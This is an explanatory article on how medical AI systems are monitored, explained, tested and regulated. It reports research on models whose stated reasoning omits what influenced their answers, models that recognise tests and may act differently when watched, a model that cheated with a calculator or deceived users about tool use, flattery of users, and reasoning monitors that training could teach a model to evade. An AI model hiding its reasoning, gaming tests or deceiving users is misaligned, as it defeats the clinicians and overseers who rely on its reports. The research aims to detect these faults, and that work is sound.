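Doctronic's plan also has a language model check every conversation for mistakes. The model can check far more conversations than physicians could, but physicians would still have to review some of the ones it passed to find out how many mistakes it misses.

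This monitoring is harder when a supplier updates the underlying model, because the earlier results belong to the old version. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health policy researcher Michelle Mello warns that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's stages are based on the number of patients, not the model version, and Doctronic promises regular updates in its proposal. If the company replaced its model after the 1,250th patient, the new one could begin with physicians checking as little as 5% of its work. The state can demand changes or end the pilot at any time, but it would have to know about the update to respond to it.

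Hospitals can insist on contracts that give them advance notice of updates and let them keep the old version until they have tested the new one. They can then run the new version silently on the same live cases. If the two versions give the same answer to 1,940 of 2,000 requests, physicians need to review only the other 60 to see which version does better, which would take a few days at most. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the random reviews would have to continue. Testing time is also limited, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models even if hospitals haven't finished testing the replacements.

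## What an AI system's explanations and stated reasoning show

A hospital that monitors an AI system learns of its mistakes after they happen. Clinicians might catch some of them earlier if the system gave a reason for each answer, and many people have argued that medical AI systems should be required to do this. Opponents reply that a good track record is enough, or that the reasons AI systems give are often not the real ones.

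### Whether medicine should demand explanations

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required doctors to know how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they had used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century while its mechanism was still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs helped justified their use. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer coming back, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that regulators should ask for proof of accuracy at a specific task, and that rejecting a more accurate model because nobody can explain it leads to avoidable deaths.

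The comparison with drugs works best for a fixed product with one purpose and good trials behind it. Few AI devices have been tested in published randomised trials, and a generative assistant has no single purpose. London wants hospitals to use a system only for tasks on which researchers have tested it, preferably in trials against standard care. His argument therefore does not support using a product that has neither an explanation nor a trial.

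Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is usually right. Evidence of reliability can come from the system's track record, expert judgement, comparisons of its outputs with known answers, and checks that its results don't depend on quirks of the model's design. They also criticise the common practice of making a black box transparent by running a second program to describe what the first one does, because users then need a reason to trust the second program.

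That objection doesn't apply to models simple enough to read directly. Reliability also doesn't settle what to do for a patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma accept that trusting a result does not by itself justify acting on it. They imagine a reliable algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and a full explanation of how the algorithm works would not show which of them is right.

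In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can read, such as a short list of rules, instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether it matches for today's patient.

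Her other premise is that readable models often lose little or no accuracy. This is plausible when the data are already organised into meaningful items, such as age, blood pressure and test results. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and improve its predictions. She admits that deep learning (training large neural networks with many layers) has brought major gains with images, though she thinks developers can make those models partly interpretable too. The premise is weakest for generative AI, since a list of rules cannot be used to interview a patient or summarise a long record.

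Both sides cite a pneumonia case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They found that a neural network predicted deaths from the disease more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the effect of asthma.

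London replies that the network correctly predicted what its data recorded, the risk of death under ordinary care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for something else. He has a point, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the hospital the problem, because the test records contained the same pattern. A trial that sent patients home based on the network's predictions might have revealed the problem after some of them died, while someone reading the simpler model could have found it without risk to anyone.

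Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and concludes that they make a strong case against using black-box AI autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. In supervised use, a clinician is there to catch the AI's mistakes, so it matters whether explanations help the clinician do that.

### Why a heat map can look right when the answer is wrong

The usual explanation for an image-reading model's answer is a heat map, or saliency map, which is a coloured layer over the scan. One way to make it is to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the model's score for a diagnosis, then colour the most influential pixels red. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works with larger areas. It weights the patterns the network has detected in each part of the image by how much they raise the score.

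A heat map shows which pixels affected a model's output, but not how the model used them. Suppose a model classifies a chest image as pneumonia and the map highlights the lower right lung. The doctor sees a white patch there and feels reassured. But the patch could be a tumour or fluid, and the map would look much the same if the model had misclassified either one as pneumonia. In an example from Rudin, the map of the evidence that a photographed dog is a Siberian husky looks almost identical to the map of the evidence that it is a flute.

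*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this missing step an "interpretability gap". Clinicians fill the gap with their own medical knowledge and tend to assume that the model relied on the same features they would have used. A heat map can therefore reassure doctors most when they have already made the same mistake as the model.

Maps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study that compared seven methods with human experts at locating the signs of ten conditions on X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". However, when the map and the expert point to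 different places, this kind of comparison doesn't show whether the map misrepresents what the model used or correctly shows that the model used the wrong part of the image.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to give clinicians trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation instead. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* counters that even an approximate explanation can improve users' understanding of a system and help clinicians justify decisions.

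Approximate explanations are easier to defend when developers use them than when clinicians do. For example, researchers found that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. A developer who looks at 1,000 heat maps and finds most centred on the background has good evidence of a fault, even if many of the maps are inaccurate. A doctor with one patient has only one map, so cannot average out its errors.

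### Whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment that tested this with 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They assessed two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

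In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old people but does not indicate whether they have pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults and stop relying on the model.

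| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured against the 73.0% accuracy that clinicians achieved alone. When the model was biased, heat maps reduced the loss in accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). A moderate benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. The clinicians were answering a web survey and might have been more careful with real patients.

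Later studies of heat maps have not been much more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to only 88.5% when they also saw a heat map.

Written explanations have had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

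In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's reasoning steps may mainly have persuaded radiologists to accept good advice. The researchers conclude that the steps helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give this little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw its steps and 30.6% if they saw the short answer. Part of the radiologists' improvement came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for its steps raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps made no significant difference, though they still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right.

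Some radiologists saw a list of the model's five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Of the formats, this one most resembles medical teaching, and it did the most harm when the model was wrong. When the top diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, these radiologists adopted that diagnosis 80% of the time.

### Chain of thought and how researchers test it

The steps GPT-4 wrote are an example of chain of thought, the text a language model produces before its answer. Writing the steps often improves the answer because the model uses its earlier words to produce the next ones, much as a person works through a problem on paper. But the model also does a lot of calculation that never appears in the text. It may reach an answer early and then write steps that fit that answer.

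*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how far the stated steps correspond to the reasoning that the model actually used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they usually look for behaviour that contradicts the text. A common test works like this:

1. The tester asks a question and records the answer.
2. The tester asks it again with an added cue, such as "a senior colleague thinks this is a blood clot in the lung".
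3. If the answer changes to a blood clot, and repeated runs show that chance doesn't explain the change, the cue affected the answer.
4. The tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the colleague's opinion.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published results from a test of this kind that used general knowledge and science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese company, did so 39% of the time. For these models, both now old, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

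An AI system's stated reasoning could easily mislead a hospital by leaving out what influenced the answer. Suppose a triage nurse writes "probably anxiety" in the notes of a patient with chest pain. The model bases its answer on that guess, but its stated reasoning mentions only the patient's age, normal pulse and history of panic attacks. A doctor who reads it will wrongly think that the nurse and the model reached the same conclusion independently.

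Researchers can also expose unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* used ordinary questions, including pairs that contradict each other. If a model says yes when asked whether drug A causes more bleeding than drug B, and yes again when asked whether B causes more than A, at least one of its arguments cannot have determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning steps short or inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the steps, the model probably didn't need them.

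*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used a more detailed method on medical licensing questions. The researchers changed details of each case, such as the patient's age or a test result, and measured how much each one affected the model's answer. They compared this with how often the model's explanations treated that detail as important. A score of 1 would mean the two matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a wide uncertainty range (0.18 to 0.77). The stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower. Patients' test results often strongly affected the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

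*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical questions, found that models' explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than their explanations of wrong ones. Part of this may come from how researchers measure faithfulness. In an easy case, five findings may all point to the same diagnosis, so removing the one the model cited doesn't change the answer, and the explanation looks unfaithful even if the model did use that finding. Still, a hospital can't assume that a system with a high score also describes its reasons accurately.

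Results vary with the model, the task and the kind of cue, so figures from general knowledge questions may not apply to medicine. *Lie to Me* also cites research suggesting that a model's working text may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. Many products display only the answer and a short justification, so a hospital that wants to investigate errors should ask the vendor to keep the working text.

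### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a review of evidence that people often don't know why they did something. In one experiment, researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation give whatever reason seems plausible, and sincerely believe it.

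Doctors' stated reasons can also differ from what influenced their decisions. In the 1990s the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked British GPs to decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to many imaginary patients. The researchers calculated which details influenced the decisions and compared these with the GPs' stated reasons. The GPs had some insight into their decisions, but they often named factors that had made no detectable difference. *Walk the Talk?* used essentially the same method on language models.

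Many doctors give explanations that don't accurately describe how they reached their decisions. Hospitals still rely on these doctors, but not on their explanations alone. They also have each doctor's record of training and supervised work, which a new AI system lacks.

Questioning a colleague is useful even if she is wrong about what caused her decision. She may know something that isn't in the notes, for example that the patient looked much worse an hour ago. If someone asks whether she considered a blood clot, she may realise that she didn't and order a scan. Her answers also show what she understands, so a senior doctor can correct a misconception before it affects the next patient, and she can be held to what she said.

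A chatbot can revise a diagnosis when a doctor asks about a blood clot, and sometimes the new answer will be better. But language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, so the new answer may reflect only the doctor's suggestion. The chatbot also usually has no information about the patient beyond what somebody typed, and correcting it in one conversation may have no effect on the next.

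Rerunning a case with a detail such as the patient's age changed is a better test than asking the chatbot whether that detail affected its advice.

### What stated reasoning is still good for

An AI system's stated reason can justify its answer even if the system didn't use that reason to reach it. Suppose a system recommends halving a drug's dose because the patient's kidneys are failing. The doctor can look up the kidney test and the drug's instructions. If both support the lower dose, the doctor has a good reason to prescribe it, whether the model used that reason or copied a similar case from its training data. This works only when the doctor can check every important step. Even then, the hidden process that produced the answer may produce bad advice for the next patient.

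A reviewer learns much more from finding a mistake in a model's stated reasoning than from finding none. If the model writes that a patient takes no blood thinners when the record lists warfarin, something has gone wrong, whatever determined the answer. Finding no mistakes is less informative because a model can write sound steps and leave out what influenced its answer.

Chain of thought may be more dependable on difficult problems. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which argued that the text can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. The usual tests make omissions easy because they hint at an answer, which a model can copy without writing anything down. But when a task has too many steps for the model to do internally, it has to write some of them out. Working out a chemotherapy schedule from a patient's weight,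 kidney function and earlier doses might be such a task, while recognising a common rash probably isn't.

A hospital can monitor an AI system by having software search its reasoning text for signs of trouble and send those cases to a clinician. Suppose the system makes 100 serious errors a year and 30 of them leave some trace in the text. Finding those 30 is worth the effort, but the hospital cannot assume the cases without a trace are safe, since they include the other 70 errors. Developers should avoid training a model to produce text that passes the search, because it could learn to leave out the traces and keep making the errors.

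## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, and what looking inside a model adds

A model's answers and its stated reasons are both behaviour, and many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on a test. Suppose every pneumonia X-ray in a test set shows a white patch in the lung, carries the label of a portable scanner and shows a patient lying down, while no healthy patient's X-ray has any of these features. The three features can occur in eight combinations, but the test contains only two. A system can answer yes or no for each of the other six without affecting its score, so 2⁶, or 64, different rules would score 100%. One of these rules uses only the white patch, but another uses only the scanner label and would miss every pneumonia patient X-rayed on an ordinary scanner.

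Thousands more cases of the same two kinds would eliminate none of the 64 rules, whereas one standing patient with pneumonia would eliminate half of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee how a system will behave from a finite number of queries. Test results are still evidence, but the test can't show that future cases will resemble the tested ones in whatever the system responds to.

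A doctor could in principle pass an exam using rules that fail on the next patient, but examiners can mostly ignore this risk because they know how people learn medicine. They know much less about how a language model gets its answers, and a very capable model can pick up cues that the testers never noticed. Some of these cues are accidents of the test data, and others may reveal that the model is being tested.

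### A COVID-19 detector that relied on the wrong parts of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that AI could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way to find out what such models learn. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources was therefore a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in the data but is unrelated to the disease.

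The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some less worrying explanations for the drop. Simpler models had a similar drop, and it remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

They then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the small markers that label the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. Because heat maps can mislead, the researchers ran an ordinary behavioural test, swapping markers between positive and negative images, and it confirmed the fault. A marker typical of the positive images raised the model's estimate of the odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the estimates more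 than swapping random patches of the same size did.

Testing at a new hospital exposed this shortcut, but it won't expose one that works at both hospitals. For example, models can detect from an X-ray whether the beam entered from the front or the back, and many hospitals take the front view mainly when patients are too ill to stand. A model that relies on that view could appear to identify severe disease wherever anyone tests it. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

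Developers can also hide a fault by training a model to do well on the obvious test for it. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that current safety training masks biased associations in medical language models without removing them, and that these associations can still affect decisions. The evidence comes from less direct questions, including a version of the word-association test that psychologists use on people. Better behavioural tests can therefore reveal some hidden faults without anyone looking inside the model.

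### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests, but not whether they then behave differently. Li and colleagues gave 12 models records of chats and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because models probably notice tests less often when nobody asks them.

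Developers and outside testers also count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming (secretly working against its developers' or users' wishes). Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

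The rate does not always rise from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute found less unprompted awareness of being tested in a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a newer model mentioned testing about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in response to real users' prompts. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

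Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of several models. In every model, a probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites evidence that such probes often respond mainly to the format of a prompt. A probe can therefore tell a multiple-choice question from a worried patient's message even if the model has no concept of a test.

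Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models comply with requests when they seem to be under observation and when they do not. Only five showed a gap of more than 1%. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to recognising tests changed models' behaviour on safety tests. The effect seems to be real in some models and small or absent in many others.

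No published study appears to have measured evaluation awareness in medical testing. Li and colleagues used 13 benchmarks, none designed for medicine. Medical test cases could well be easy to recognise, since few patients describe their symptoms as neatly as an exam question does. If so, tests might understate a chatbot's error rate in use. Suppose a chatbot makes serious errors in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 4% of the rest. If it recognises 80% of test cases, its measured error rate will be 1.6%. If it mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, its error rate in use will be 3.7%.

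Still, the gaps that researchers have found in medicine so far between tests and use have more ordinary explanations than evaluation awareness. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes them to unstated assumptions in the tests, such as the expectation that the user will describe the problem clearly. In the *Nature Medicine* trial with members of the public, for example, researchers blamed the interaction between users and chatbots.

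### Testing with ordinary requests

Clinicians may also behave differently when watched, so medical educators sometimes send actors to clinics unannounced. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* describes one such study, in which only 5% of clinicians cleaned their hands before examinations and the teams screened only 15% of patients for depression. An announced visit might have missed these omissions, but there is no figure for the same clinicians when they knew they were being watched, so the study doesn't show how much observation would have changed their behaviour.

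For AI, the closest equivalent is a test made from real requests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a test from the task itself or from an unrealistic setting. Tasks that models never do in real use may always look like tests. People already ask chatbots about rashes and chest pain every day, so testers of medical AI mainly have to make the setting realistic.

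*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale attempt by OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about its use of tools. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. The models' suspicion that they were being tested was close to its level in real use. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only the types that involve disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those types, the new method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%.

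The method was less reliable at predicting exact rates. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one form of cheating involving a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, their forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

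A hospital could similarly replay past messages from its own patients, much as it would run a system silently on live cases. The requests would be realistic, but they would cover only services the hospital already offers. For example, it would have no past conversations to replay for a chatbot that starts prescribing next year.

### What outside auditors can see

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access that an outside auditor might have. The examples in the last column apply them to medicine.

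| Access | What the auditor can do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enter cases and read the answers | The system gives different advice to men and women |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | The system came very close to recommending another drug |
| White-box | Examine the parameters and internal activity, and retrain the model | The system represents a patient's race when nobody has stated it |
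| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests | All the positive X-rays came from different sources from the negative ones |

Training records may be the most useful of these for the effort they take. Anyone who had read where the COVID-19 images came from could have predicted trouble before training a model. Auditors who have the images can also test them for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a program can tell positive from negative images by sharpness alone, a diagnostic model could do so too. The programs found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method finds only the shortcuts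 that somebody thought to look for.

Examining a model's internal activity can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from test cases alone. Suppose a hospital worries that a triage system treats uninsured patients differently. Testing pairs of cases that differ only in insurance status could reveal a difference, but finding none might mean that the testers tried the wrong cases. If probes fail to detect a patient's insurance status in the system's internal activity, the hospital has better grounds for thinking that insurance does not affect the answer, though a better probe might still detect it.

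Companies worry that auditors would leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses remotely without copying the parameters, or work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Some of these researchers work for Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but nuclear inspections show that such arrangements are possible.

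*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. An auditor with only documents may end up assessing what the developer meant to build. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. However, it also claims that query results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, which is too strong if the model can recognise an audit or the auditor's cases differ from real ones.

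### Looking for race inside a language model

Interpretability research tries to identify what a model's internal activity represents. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied this approach to two small Google models from the Gemma 2 family. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many ideas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that translates those numbers into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea.

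Ahsan and Wallace gave the models hospital discharge summaries and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In each model, the best predictor was a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to conditions that are more common in Black patients and, more worryingly, to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

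A feature that responds to a word may have no effect on the model's answers, so the researchers tested whether this one did. They increased its activity while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the activity of a feature for white patients instead lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models stated each patient's race before answering, as instructed, but none of the reasons they then gave mentioned it, so a doctor reading those reasons would not have learned that race had affected the answer.

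This shows that making the feature unusually active can affect an answer, but not how much the feature matters when the model reads an ordinary note. To find out, Ahsan and Wallace added "African-American" or "white" to otherwise identical cases and asked about diagnoses and pain relief. Race affected how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" in all five comparisons, though in one the difference favoured Black patients. Switching off every race feature the researchers had identified changed that leaning by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five comparisons, although it overcorrected in the comparison about cocaine.

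Switching off the feature had worked better on an easier task, in which the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine. The share of these patients who were Black fell from 88% to 46%. In real notes, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical information, which would explain why removing a few features changes little.

The labels on features can also be wrong. A public catalogue described one feature as about "vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes the feature responded to the replacement of heart valves. An auditor who searched the catalogue for features related to surgery would have missed it. The study covers only two small models and notes from one hospital, although the researchers saw similar associations in a larger OpenAI model.

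### Whether regulators should require interpretability

Results like these make it hard to argue that regulators should refuse to approve a medical AI system until someone can explain its internal activity. There is no agreed standard for how good an explanation must be. *Position* (2025), a paper about the uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), cites a research team that reported "negative results" on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Many medical companies rent a foundation model from another company and can't see inside it. Under a strict requirement, regulators might therefore keep the most accurate systems from patients and approve weaker ones that are easier to inspect.

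These objections don't apply to training records. A regulator needs no scientific advance to ask where the training images came from and which patients they include. If a company builds on someone else's model, the regulator may have to ask the supplier, which is more a legal difficulty than a technical one.

*Position* argues for using SAEs to discover things that researchers didn't know to look for. In medicine, this would mean using interpretability to choose further behavioural tests. If an auditor found a feature that linked race with violence, testers could take several hundred real notes, change only the patient's race and ask the system about restraints, sedation and security staff. They might never have thought of those questions otherwise. The answers would be evidence even if the auditor had misunderstood the feature.

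A false lead would waste perhaps a day of testing, but a missed fault could harm patients if a hospital skipped other tests because the inspection found nothing. Ahsan and Wallace found that changing the patient's race in the notes changed the models' outputs, even though switching off the race features barely changed the results. An auditor who saw only the second finding might have wrongly concluded that race had no effect on the models' outputs.

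## What current rules, clinicians and patients ask for

US and EU law mainly require evidence that a medical AI system is safe and performs well, and the amount depends on what the company says the product is for. Some products need no review. Neither US nor EU law requires a company to explain a model's internal activity before selling the system. Patients and clinicians tend to want more evidence than the rules require, though not always the same kind.

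### When US law treats software as a medical device

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Because the law looks at the intended use, the same language model can be a device in one product and not in another. There are three main routes to market:

| Route | Type of device | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, often shown by tests on stored cases |
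| De Novo | New, with low or moderate risk | The benefits outweigh the risks, sometimes shown by a trial (as for IDx-DR, the eye-screening software) |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | The device is safe and effective, usually shown by clinical trials |

Most AI devices have come through the FDA's 510(k) clearance, which compares a new product with an existing one rather than with a doctor. A new scan reader can be cleared by matching an older one, even if the older one never improved patients' health. Small losses in performance can therefore add up from one product to the next, which is called biocreep. If the FDA authorises a company's plan for future changes, the company can also retrain its model within agreed limits without applying again.

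Mondaq (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its general guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. In it, the FDA had asked developers to show that the software's output is medically related to the patient's condition, that the software processes its data correctly, and that the output is accurate for the intended patients. The withdrawal did not change the law. The FDA still listed the withdrawn document among its existing policies when it reissued its guidance on decision support three weeks later.

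### Advice that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
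4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

IDx-DR does not qualify for the exemption because it analyses photographs of the eye. A language model that reads typed notes and suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor could meet all four conditions, and its maker would then not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their carers, which the FDA treats as a device.

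The condition about independent review matters most for generative AI. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a briefing by two FDA officials, lists what a company should tell clinicians to meet it, including the product's purpose, the information it needs, the data behind it and the results of any clinical validation, all in plain language. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown.

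These recommendations concern what clinicians have the chance to check, but a company does not have to show that clinicians using its product catch mistakes. The physicians who reviewed CORA's answers could see its sources but caught only about a third of its errors. A product could therefore meet the condition even if its users accept most of its wrong advice.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

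The FDA issued new guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Such guidance isn't binding, but companies rely on it to decide whether to apply for clearance.

Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation was a device, while software that offered a list of options could be exempt. The FDA still says that a single recommendation fails the legal test. However, it now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It has also dropped its 2022 statement that any risk score for a specific disease makes software a device. Its examples show where it now draws the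 line:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |
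| Chooses a care pathway for long-term back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury |

The software in the left-hand column can still do serious harm, for example by suggesting the wrong antibiotic and leaving an infection untreated. The FDA classifies software by the type of data and the urgency of the decision, not by how often the software is wrong.

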